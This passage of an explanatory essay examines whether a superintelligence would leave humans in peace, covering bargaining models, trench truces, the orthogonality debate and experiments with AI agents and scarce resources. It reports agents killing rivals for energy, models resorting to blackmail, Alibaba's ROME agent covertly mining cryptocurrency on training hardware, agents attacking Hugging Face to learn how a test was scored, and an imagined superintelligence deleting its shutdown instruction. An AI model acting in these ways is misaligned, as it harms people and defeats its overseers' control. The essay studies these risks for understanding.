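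In their example, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so 1,667 deals are worth 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. They ignore discounting and say that including it would generally just require more deals, but this is true only if both sides are patient enough. If each side values each deal at δ times the one before, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. With a δ of 0.999, the series would never be worth more than 3,000.

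How patient an AI must be to prefer trading over taking depends on how often the two sides trade. A yearly discount factor of about 0.80 is enough if they make one deal a day, but it has to be above 0.9994 if they make only one a year. An AI that made thousands of deals a day could be very impatient and still prefer trade, provided each deal was worth as much as in those cases.

Mistrust can also prevent trade that would benefit both sides. If one side attacks while the other is trying to trade, the trader gets nothing, so a side that expects an attack does better by attacking first. If peaceful trade is worth 10,000 to each side in the long run, trading is the better choice unless the chance of an attack is above 83 percent. If trade is worth only 5,500, attacking is better once that chance is above 33 percent. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, while AIs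 are still weak, to show that humans intend to trade.

There is evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are about people, who all need roughly the same things to live and can't easily replace their trading partners with machines.

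### Why both sides might still fight

Peace can leave both sides better off even when they have nothing to trade, because war destroys things that both want. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side would get 40 percent on average by fighting, so both would do better under any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that.

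If the AI becomes more likely to win, a deal is still possible, but humans get less. Let p be the AI's chance of winning and d the share of resources that war would destroy. The AI expects to get p(1 − d) of the resources by fighting, so it will accept a deal only if humans keep at most 1 − p(1 − d).

| AI's chance of winning | Share that war destroys | Least humans would accept | Most the AI would leave them |
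|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 99% | 20% | 0.8% | 20.8% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

Even 1 percent of a large enough total could keep everyone alive. But if the AI were certain to win and could do so without destroying anything, it would gain nothing by leaving humans any share.

Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could make war more destructive for the AI, for example with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. Retreating armies have burned crops for the same reason. Losing that production would hurt the AI more than it would hurt people, who do most of their computing on ordinary hardware. But the AI would have a strong reason to disable the system before doing anything else.

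A deal that suits both sides today may also fail if one of them is growing stronger. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, and the AI has a 50 percent chance of winning now but will have a 99 percent chance next year. Humans can expect 40 percent of the resources if they fight now. If they wait, the AI will have no reason to leave them more than 20.8 percent. It could promise them 45 percent, and if it kept that promise, both sides would do better than if they fought now. But nobody could force it to do so next year. People who foresee this have a reason to attack now, and an AI that expects them to attack has a reason to attack first.

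Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The version with a rising power is known as the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power. Salib and Goldstein think gains from trade can outweigh this fear, because a side that attacks gives up all future trade with the other side.

They acknowledge that the rights they propose could also make the problem worse, since an AI could spend its earnings on becoming more powerful. They would therefore forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence, and might require them to record how they use their computing power. They add that moderately powerful AIs without rights would attack anyway, so at worst the rights would delay the war. That follows from their game, but if such an AI would have stayed obedient without rights,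 giving it property would create a new danger.

Salib and Goldstein think these incentives might still influence a superintelligence that was short of chips, since it might want human workers. But they concede that rights would make no difference to an AI that could easily defeat humanity and had no use for human labour. They write that humans "are dead either way" if the first AIs that people consider for rights are that powerful.

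## Would a superintelligence adopt live and let live as a moral rule?

A superintelligence that could easily defeat humanity and had no use for human labour might still leave people alone if it had a rule against harming them. This rule of live and let live would protect people even after the machine found a use for their land, whereas merely having no reason to attack would not. Similarly, someone who owns a bicycle has no reason to steal an unlocked one, but if hers breaks down, only a rule against stealing will stop her. The machine might arrive at such a rule through long dealings with people, by reasoning about morality, or from human writing.

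### Truces in the trenches

In the First World War, British and German soldiers in opposing trenches often avoided killing each other, against their generals' wishes. The sociologist Tony Ashworth estimated that this happened during about a third of British divisions' spells at the front. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, used these truces to explain how enemies can come to cooperate without being forced to.

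In his chapter on the trenches (also available as *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*), Axelrod describes how many truces began without agreement. Both sides fetched their rations after dark, so that hour became quiet. Heavy rain stopped the fighting, and sometimes nobody resumed it when the weather improved. Soldiers also realised that the enemy could copy whatever they did. One wrote that his side could easily shell the road crowded with the enemy's ration wagons, but that the enemy would then cut off his side's food.

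The truces lasted because the same small units faced each other for long periods. When a battalion left the front line, its men explained the arrangement to their replacements. Each side also showed that it could retaliate. German snipers fired at spots on cottage walls until they cut a hole, and one soldier reported that the Germans answered every rifle grenade with three.

The gun crews had less to fear from retaliation than the infantry, so they had less to gain from a truce. The infantry tried to keep the gunners friendly, and one German gunner recalled gifts of delicacies. A superintelligence that people could barely hurt would be in a similar position, except that the gunners had comrades in the trenches who would suffer if the gunners broke the peace.

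The truces ended when headquarters began ordering raids, in which 10 to 200 men attacked the enemy's trenches. Soldiers could pretend to shoot, but they couldn't fake a raid, because headquarters expected prisoners or casualties. After a raid, neither side knew what the other would do, and the retaliation grew out of control.

### When is it worth keeping the peace?

Axelrod treats trench warfare as a prisoner's dilemma that the same two sides play repeatedly. In his standard example, each side gets 3 points if both hold their fire (the reward) and 1 point if both attack (the punishment). If only one side attacks, it gets 5 points (the temptation) and the other gets 0.

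Attacking is the better choice in a single meeting, but repeated meetings can change this. Let T be the temptation, R the reward, P the punishment and δ the discount factor. If the other side cooperates until someone attacks it and then fights forever, keeping the peace is worth R/(1 − δ) and attacking is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Peace is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the discount factor must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. The next table shows what happens as the stronger side loses less by fighting. The last two columns assume a discount factor of 0.9.

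| Stronger side's payoff when both fight | Discount factor needed for peace | Value of peace | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 30 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 30 | 23 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 30 | 31.1 |
| 4 | 2 (impossible) | 30 | 41 |

In the last row, the stronger side no longer faces a prisoner's dilemma. It gets 4 per round from fighting and only 3 from peace, so the threat of endless war can't restrain it, however patient it is. This is true even if the weaker side is desperate for peace.

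Axelrod's discount factor also includes the chance that the two sides will meet again. A machine that values the next round at 99 percent of this one, but sees only an even chance of it happening, has a combined factor of 0.495, which is just too low for peace even in the first row. Axelrod also assumes that neither side can eliminate the other, which a superintelligence might be able to do. If both sides know which meeting will be their last, neither has a reason to hold back in it. They then have no reason to hold back in the one before, and so on back to the first.

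Several superintelligences could keep a truce among themselves because each could hurt the others. In *Superintelligence and ethics*, Wood (2024), who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, doubts that this would protect humans. He points out that the rival powers of Europe often failed to stop each other from mistreating the peoples they colonised, and that Native Americans suffered even more from diseases that the colonisers hadn't meant to spread. He concludes that peaceful coexistence depends on a rough balance of power.

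The statistician Andrew Gelman thinks Axelrod misunderstood the trenches. Gelman argues that shooting at the enemy wasn't in a soldier's interest, while Axelrod holds that weakening the enemy improved a unit's chances of survival if the generals later ordered a major battle there. *No Prisoner's Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, endorses Gelman's objection. Gelman also makes the point on Good Authority, where he notes that the political scientist Joanne Gowa made it in a 1986 review of Axelrod's book.

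If Gelman is right, many soldiers may have held their fire simply because they had nothing to gain by shooting, which is the kind of peace the peace argument predicts. But the generals had something to gain from fighting, and their raids ended the truces. A machine that can always use more energy is more like the generals than the soldiers.

### Selection produced cooperation too

Axelrod wrote another chapter with the biologist William Hamilton, about cooperation in living things from bacteria to birds. They argue that natural selection can favour cooperation even between unrelated organisms that can't foresee the results of their actions. An organism that gets help by returning it tends to leave more offspring, which tend to behave the same way.

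If an AI lacks inborn aggression because it never evolved, it also lacks any inborn tendency to return favours, which is a problem for the argument that it would be peaceful. Bostrom similarly thinks that an intelligent alien from a social species might be loyal to its group, resent freeloaders and worry about its reputation, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of these things. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that morality is an evolutionary adaptation, so an AI won't have it unless people build it in.

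An AI wouldn't need an instinct to see when reciprocity was worthwhile. The soldiers worked much of it out for themselves, and a superintelligence could do the calculation above in an instant. But it would then cooperate only as long as it expected to benefit.

Some of the soldiers acted on more than self-interest. Axelrod quotes a British officer who found his men and the Germans standing on their parapets. Shells then arrived, both sides took cover, and the British started swearing at the Germans. A German from a Saxon unit climbed onto his parapet and shouted an apology, saying he hoped nobody was hurt and blaming the Prussian artillery. Axelrod thinks the man felt real moral regret, and that long cooperation had made the two sides care about each other and therefore value peace more.

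That kind of change could protect people even from a very powerful machine. In the last row of the table, where fighting is worth 4, peace becomes possible if the machine values it at 4.5 instead of 3. It then needs a discount factor of (5 − 4.5)/(5 − 4), or 0.5 again. But the soldiers could come to care about their enemies because the soldiers were human, and we have no reason to assume that cooperation would have the same effect on an AI. The soldiers also wanted revenge when raids killed their friends, and an AI without evolved feelings might lack that desire too.

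### Would a superintelligence discover that harming people is wrong?

Some people expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out that it should not harm humans. For this to happen, there must be moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants. The machine must discover them and be moved to act on them, and they must require it to leave humans alone. Someone who gave each of these four conditions an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of all four at about 41 percent.

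According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence does not guarantee the second and third steps. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to reach a goal. He allows for a few exceptions to the thesis. For example, a very simple system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

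The thesis is easiest to defend if David Hume was right that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone. In that case, a machine could know that killing is wrong and have no desire to avoid it, just as someone can know that a stamp is rare without wanting to own it. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. Even if moral beliefs do motivate, a stronger desire could override them, or a machine could be a brilliant planner but lack the ability to grasp moral truths. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning.

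The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for inferring from it that hostile AI is likely. The criticism is fair, because the likelihood depends on how developers build AI. But the thesis is enough to answer anyone who thinks that intelligence alone guarantees good behaviour.

### Does the argument for risk use two meanings of intelligence?

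Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for fearing AI relies on an ambiguity. (This is the philosopher Vincent Müller, not the biologist Viktor Müller who wrote about evolvable AI.) They set the case out as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
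3. So superintelligent AI could destroy humanity.

Müller and Cannon say that "intelligence" in the first premise means the general ability humans have, to a greater degree. In the second premise, it means the ability to achieve a goal without questioning that goal, which they call instrumental intelligence. They accept each premise under its own meaning of the word, but don't think both can be true under a single meaning.

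If intelligence means general ability, they doubt the second premise. People can reflect on their goals, change them and act on the new ones. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether the counting was worth doing, so a system that exceeds human thinking in nearly every domain should be able to ask that too.

Müller and Cannon question whether the first premise holds if intelligence means only the instrumental kind. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero already far outplay humans, but they have no information about the world beyond the board and pose no threat. Pessimists imagine a Go-playing superintelligence that thinks of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone who might switch it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think of these things would never consider that killing is bad or that it should keep its promises. They still think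 purely instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the Go machine could consider these ideas and reject them. If the machine values only winning at Go, killing everyone is bad by its values only if that leads to fewer wins. Greater intelligence could make the machine less likely to believe that killing is bad in any other sense, just as it makes people less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

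Häggström, a mathematician, applies the same reasoning to a machine deciding whether to give up making paperclips and protect ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips each would produce. Keeping its current goal will usually produce more, so the machine keeps it. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't recognise that ecosystems were worth more. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its goal had always been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, rather than simply to make paperclips.

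This is a convincing reply for a machine with a single, clear goal. Müller and Cannon's point about game-playing programs is also weaker now that companies build agents that work in many environments. But Häggström says that people change their goals partly because they don't know exactly what those goals are. Anthropic's researchers find many vague and conflicting aims in current models, and a machine with such aims might reflect in much the way Müller and Cannon describe. Their argument doesn't show which of those aims the machine would end up following.

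### Adopting a rule in order to be trusted

Even a machine with a clear goal might have a reason to change it. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that misses out on deals because others don't trust it. The agent could make keeping its promises one of its final goals and let the others check that it had made the change.

A live and let live rule might solve the commitment problem from the previous section, in which nobody could trust a rising AI's promise to leave humans 45 percent of all resources. If the AI made itself unable to break that promise, it could keep the other 55 percent without a war. The rule would start as a bargain but would still protect humans after they lost the power to enforce it.

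The AI would have this reason to bind itself only while humans could still hurt it or offer it something. People would also need a reliable way to check how it had changed its goals. Other AIs might find such checks easier, so AIs could make binding deals with each other that left humans out.

### Would moral truth favour leaving humans alone?

Häggström allows that "bad" may have an objective meaning, independent of anyone's goals. He thinks this leaves some questions unsettled but doesn't defeat the argument for AI risk. One example he gives of a standard outside the machine's goals is how many times people or machines break the Ten Commandments. A Go-playing machine could agree that killing everyone would break them many times and still not care.

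A machine that did care about moral truth might reach conclusions that humans wouldn't like. Müller and Cannon mention the possibility that ending the human species would be the most ethical thing to do, though they say we should probably not call that outcome a risk. Wood compares a superintelligence to an anthropologist living with a tribe that sacrifices children. When the elders tell her she has a moral duty to give up her own son, she rejects their morality as the product of ignorance. Wood's imaginary superintelligence likewise finds an instruction in its code to let humans switch it off, judges it barbaric and deletes it as a bug.

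Live and let live is also only one rule a moral agent might adopt. The philosopher David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to end suffering in nature, which could include redesigning carnivores to eat plants. A superintelligence with similar ideals might see humans as Pearce sees lions, and would then interfere with us in trying to do good. The peace argument therefore depends on a superintelligence arriving at a particular morality, one that gives humans the right to keep living in their own way.

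### Values learned from human writing

Heylighen thinks the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn values and knowledge together. Public writing mostly condemns murder and theft, so a model that learns to predict it also learns what people approve of. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly write something like "morally wrong". Heylighen adds that models seem to get better at moral reasoning as they get better at reasoning in general. On this view, a superintelligence built from language models could have a rule against killing from the start.

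But human writing also contains a lot of conquest, and often praises the conquerors. Wood notes that almost every ethical system forbids killing, but that people have often applied the ban only to members of their own group. Many who say life is precious also eat pigs and chickens. A model that learned human morality accurately would learn these exceptions too, and might treat other AIs as its own group and humans as outsiders. But it might well count humans as part of its group, because nearly everything it read would be by humans and from a human point of view. Wood also describes a long countertrend towards seeking prosperity for the wider community, and a model could learn from that too.

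A model can also state a value without acting on it. So can intelligent people, according to A. Nobody, whose examples include Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed three people with homemade bombs. Completing a sentence about killing shows that a model has learned what people usually say. In Anthropic's experiment, most models resorted to blackmail, although the writing they were trained on surely condemns it.

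Heylighen accepts part of this objection. He says that current AI has "acquired preferences" rather than "inherent values", and that these lack the persistence that biology gives our values. He finds this reassuring, but if a model's learned values are weaker than inherited ones, they may also restrain it less. He relies on developers to test models, strengthen their guardrails and retrain the ones that misbehave, but developers could do this only as long as the model did not prevent it.

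Two of the 2026 experiments described earlier give some idea of how stable such values are. In the study by Tice and colleagues, the effect of reading about well-behaved AI lasted through further training as an assistant, which suggests that values from early training can survive later training that pushes in the same direction. But Hao and Ho's short dialogues changed what models tried to protect, so a small amount of training of another kind may alter a model's preferences. Neither experiment followed a model through months of work or let it redesign itself.

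A superintelligence would probably go through many more changes than these models did. Bostrom warns that even a digital copy of a human brain might not keep the person's values, because copying or later improvements could corrupt them. If sparing people took few resources, even a weak learned concern for them could protect them, but it would have to survive all these changes.

Häggström's paperclip argument also applies to an AI with good values. A machine that valued leaving people in peace would judge any new goal by that standard, so it would have a reason to protect the value from change. Much therefore depends on what the machine values when it first becomes able to resist correction. If its rule at that point protected only its builders, it would have the same reason to keep that rule.

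## What have experiments with AI agents and scarce resources found?

Nobody can test how a superintelligence would treat weaker agents, but researchers have put simpler agents into small worlds with limited food to see whether they took it from each other. Programs that never evolved should have little reason to fight if competitive motives come only from evolution, but they should fight whenever it helps them with their task if instrumental convergence is right.

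### DeepMind's apple gatherers

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes an early test of this kind at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In their game, Gathering, two agents move around a grid and pick up apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1, and a new one appears in the same place after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. The hits themselves bring neither agent a reward or penalty, so the shooter can gain only time alone with the apples.

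The agents were small neural networks that began by acting at random and learned by trial and error over 40 million steps. They weren't trained on any human text, so they couldn't copy human rivalry. The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit, and counted how often the agents fired.

The agents learned to fire more often when apples grew back slowly or a hit removed the rival for longer. When the payoffs put individual and common interests in conflict, the game was usually a prisoner's dilemma.

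This is evidence against premise 3 of the peace argument, because the agents learned to disable each other even though they were rewarded only for apples. The designers did create competition by training two agents on one supply of apples, as a defender of the argument could point out, but a superintelligence that shared a supply of energy with humans would be in a similar position.

More patient agents were more aggressive, probably because an agent has to spend time aiming at its rival before it can collect the apples alone. The apples grow back whether or not the rival is there, so a patient agent has no reason to spare its rival. In Thompson's model of a machine that taxes people, patience had the opposite effect, because the machine's future income depended on what those people produced.

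Larger networks also fired more. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, so a small network may never master it. But larger networks cooperated more in the second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are close when one catches it. In that game, working together is the harder skill. Greater ability helped the agents learn whichever difficult behaviour earned a reward, so the two games are not evidence that cleverer agents are generally more peaceful or more aggressive.

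### Why plenty brought peace

The best support for the peace argument came from the version of Gathering in which apples grew back fastest. Even the patient agents did not learn to attack there. A single agent couldn't pick the apples as fast as they appeared, so it lost nothing by having a rival.

This supports premise 4, that there is enough for everyone, but the result depends on how much one agent can use. Suppose an agent can pick at most 10 apples a minute, and two agents split the apples when there are too few for both to pick that many.

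| Apples that grow each minute | Most one agent can pick | Its apples with a rival | Its apples alone | Gain from removing the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 40 | 15 | 30 | 15 |

The second and third rows have the same supply of apples, but the agent in the third row can pick faster, and that is enough to make removing its rival worthwhile. DeepMind's agents could not increase the number of apples they were able to pick, but a superintelligence could build more machines.

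The two agents were also equally strong and couldn't talk, so they had no way to agree on how to divide the resources. Language models can at least discuss the problem.

### Language models that can starve

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models into a world based on Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents gather sugar on a grid. Their version has 900 squares. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and gains 50 when it reaches a food source. It can send messages, give energy to a neighbour, kill a neighbour and take its energy, or use 150 units to create a new agent.

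In the prompt, the researchers gave the models no goal and did not tell them to survive. But they did say that an agent would die if its energy fell below zero, and that agents could "attack and kill other agents" for their energy. Each turn, they asked the agent for its "thoughts and feelings". They also tried milder wording, such as "attack" on its own, and saw similar behaviour.

Masumori and Ikegami tested reproduction where food was plentiful, using only GPT-4o-mini because large populations were expensive to run. Agents couldn't share or attack. They created new agents without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps, with few deaths. Most reproduced soon after they had the 150 units of energy required, though some saved up much more first. Masumori and Ikegami see this as a sign of an inner drive to reproduce. But an agent with spare energy and no goal had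 little else to do in this world, and the prompt listed reproduction among its options.

In a longer test, agents could also share and attack, and the researchers capped the population at 60. GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents tended to share less when they attacked more. GPT-4.1-mini agents often tried to reproduce and rarely shared, but did not attack. The paper plots these rates over 1,000 steps but doesn't list the numbers.

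When food was concentrated in two rich patches, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly settled down once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, as one might expect of a system with a bounded goal. GPT-4o agents kept exploring even though they had enough.

### Two agents and no food

To test extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. If both stood still, they would last about 20 steps. Killing the other immediately could give the survivor about 20 more. In a second version, the researchers added "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt.

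| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, told it was a game | Shared, told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

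Only GPT-4o's attack rate rose above 80 percent, although the paper's summary says this happened in the strongest models. The newer GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. Five of the eight models killed nobody, even though they were about to starve and the prompt told them how to get more energy.

Masumori and Ikegami don't state how many trials they ran. Every percentage they report is a multiple of one sixth, and their averages for sharing fit six trials per model, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five trials out of six. The sample is so small that a model with a 30 percent chance of attacking in each trial would still have a 12 percent chance of never attacking.

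The test is also weak evidence about premise 4, because the researchers removed all the food and left the other agent as the only source of energy, whereas the peace argument assumes that a superintelligence could get what it needs elsewhere. The attacks are more relevant to premise 3, since they show that, in a simulation, a system with no evolutionary past can kill to stay alive.

### Instinct or imitation?

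Masumori and Ikegami think the models learned this behavior from human writing, which is full of people trying to survive. One attacker sent its victim the message: "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." This could be a line from a film, and a model trained on thousands of stories about starving castaways might simply be continuing the scenario the way such stories usually go.

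GPT-4o attacked much less when it was told it was playing a game. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that its attacks in the original version reflected a real survival instinct, since an agent that thinks it is only playing has no life to save. But the sentence about the game might also have reminded the model of a different kind of story. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked just as often either way, which fits neither account well. If there were six trials per version and the sentence had no effect, a change as large as GPT-4o's, in either direction, would still occur about 8 percent of the time.

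In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch a treasure from beyond a poisoned area and warned them that entering the area would soon kill them. GPT-4o and three smaller models obeyed in only a third of the trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed. A strong survival instinct should have stopped those three, so an instruction could outweigh whatever the models had absorbed from human writing about survival, as in the shutdown tests.

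If the models were imitating people, the attacks still count against the argument that a superintelligence would be peaceful, but they are weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, because the models had no goal except whatever they inferred from the scene. A model that imitates people might be dangerous in situations that resemble violent stories but harmless in others where taking resources would be just as useful.

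### Sharing a lake

The GovSim experiments in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gave language models a clear reason to limit their catches. Five copies of a model fished from the same lake, which held up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately chose their catches, saw what everyone had taken, and talked. The remaining fish then doubled, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons were left, the stock collapsed.

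If the five agents take all the fish in the first month, they get 20 tons each and the fishing is over. If each takes 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100, and each agent has 120 tons after a year. Even a selfish agent would do better if the whole group limited its catch. Two other versions of the experiment used the same arithmetic for sheep on a shared pasture and factories on a shared river.

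The researchers ran each version five times per model. The next table combines the results of all three versions for the models that made the resource last a year in at least one run.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 |

Many of the weaker models used up the whole resource in the first month. Piatti and colleagues think these models failed mainly because they didn't work out the long-term effects of their choices. Reminding models that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount extended survival by four months on average. Models that scored higher on separate tests of reasoning about the resource also made it last longer. The more successful models overused the resource by 22 percent more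 when they couldn't communicate.

These models are old, and newer ones may do better. Researchers still use the game. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs it with GPT-4.1 and three other models to study how relationships between agents affect cooperation.

If poor reasoning caused most of the collapses, greater intelligence should make agents better at sharing. This is encouraging for a world of roughly equal AIs that depend on each other's restraint. But agents in GovSim can't remove one another, as the apple gatherers could. An agent with the lake to itself could take 50 tons a month, or 600 a year, instead of the 120 a year it could take by sharing. An agent clever enough to preserve the fish might also realize that it would gain by getting rid of the other fishers.

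Piatti and colleagues tested an agent that was indifferent to the others. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to work out how to share before a newcomer joined them, with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent, and agents' average catch fell from 66 units to 34.8. In one successful run, the newcomer started with a large catch but took less after talking with the others.

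Indifference caused damage in this experiment, although discussion sometimes limited the damage. The newcomer was no stronger than the others and needed them to leave enough fish for it. A superintelligence that could take the lake would not need their cooperation or approval.

### Alibaba's ROME agent

In all these experiments, the researchers designed the shortage and listed the possible actions. Reports in early 2026 described an agent that took resources when nobody had set up a test of this. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that an agent called ROME had secretly started mining cryptocurrency. A team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, built ROME for programming and other tasks with many steps.

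The developers' own paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), confirms that an agent used some of the processors provided for training to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations that earn digital money. The task prompts contained no request for mining, and the agent did not need it to complete the tasks. The mining took computing power away from training and raised the team's costs.

The press added an explanation that the paper doesn't give. ETV Bharat's *Alibaba's AI Model Autonomously Mined Cryptocurrency And Created Network Tunnels During Training* (2026) reported that, according to the team, ROME had discovered strategies for acquiring resources while pursuing its training objective. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked the episode to the theory of convergent instrumental goals. The developers call the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of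 using tools during reinforcement learning, which could mean that the agent mined to get money for some purpose or that the mining was an accidental by-product of its training. They don't say what the agent would have done with the money, how much it earned or how long it mined.

A comment in *sfv's shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong, suggests instead that the agent might have installed malicious software by mistake and that an outsider might have been behind the rest. The developers had at first suspected an outside attack or a configuration error. They changed their minds because the security alerts coincided with periods when the agent was running code, and because its logs showed it starting the relevant steps. This makes an unrelated break-in unlikely, but the alerts would also have appeared while the agent was running code if it had installed malicious software.

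The paper also leaves some doubt about which model was responsible. It attributes the episode to reinforcement learning, but the description appears in a section on preparing training data, some of which came from larger models.

If the developers are right, ROME is better evidence against premise 3 than the starving agents are, because it was not placed in a story where it faced death, and nobody had offered it mining as an option. But the mining is an example of instrumental convergence only if it served some goal of the agent's, and nobody has identified one. ROME could instead have learned from its training text that people with spare processors mine cryptocurrency, and simply copied them.

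The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had a clearer purpose. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand how their test was scored, so the attack was a means to complete a task rather than an attempt to accumulate resources.

### What result would favour the peace argument?

A better experiment would give an agent a use for more resources without threatening its survival. Suppose an agent in a simulation has to make a weather forecast as accurate as possible. The agent has some servers, and a weaker neighbour has others that the neighbour needs. The agent could take the neighbour's servers without being punished. The prompt describes the world but doesn't mention death, killing or rivals, so it gives the agent less of a story to copy.

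| Situation | What the peace argument predicts | What instrumental convergence predicts |
|---|---|---|
| More servers always improve the forecast | Leaves the neighbour alone | Takes the neighbour's servers |
| The same, but there are also many unused servers | Uses only the unused ones | Uses those first, then takes the neighbour's |
| The forecast is finished and more servers are useless | Leaves the neighbour alone | Leaves the neighbour alone |

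The first two rows would distinguish between the two views. If agents left the neighbour's servers alone even when they knew that taking them would improve the forecast, that would support the peace argument. The third row would help to detect imitation. An agent that took the servers even when they were useless to it would probably be copying a pattern from its training, so its behaviour in the other rows would be weak evidence for instrumental convergence.

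The researchers would also need to find out why an agent held back. Companies train their models to avoid harming people, so Claude 3.5 Haiku may have shared its energy because of that training. That would suggest that safeguards can work, but not that an AI is peaceful by default. Comparing models with and without such training would help show its effect. To see how much rivalry models learn from people, researchers could remove stories of human conflict from the training text, much as Tice and colleagues removed discussion of AI.

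Researchers would need to see about 300 trials without an attack, not six, to be 95 percent confident that an agent attacks less than 1 percent of the time. Even then, the agent might have realised it was in a test.

Above all, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with more capable models and a larger gap in strength between the two sides. A weak agent might leave its neighbour alone because it doesn't notice the opportunity to attack or expects to fail. If restraint stayed the same or increased as agents became better at planning and had less to fear, that would be some reason to expect it from a superintelligence. Existing studies don't settle whether restraint increases or decreases with capability. DeepMind's larger networks attacked more in Gathering, while GPT-4.1 attacked less than the older GPT-4o.
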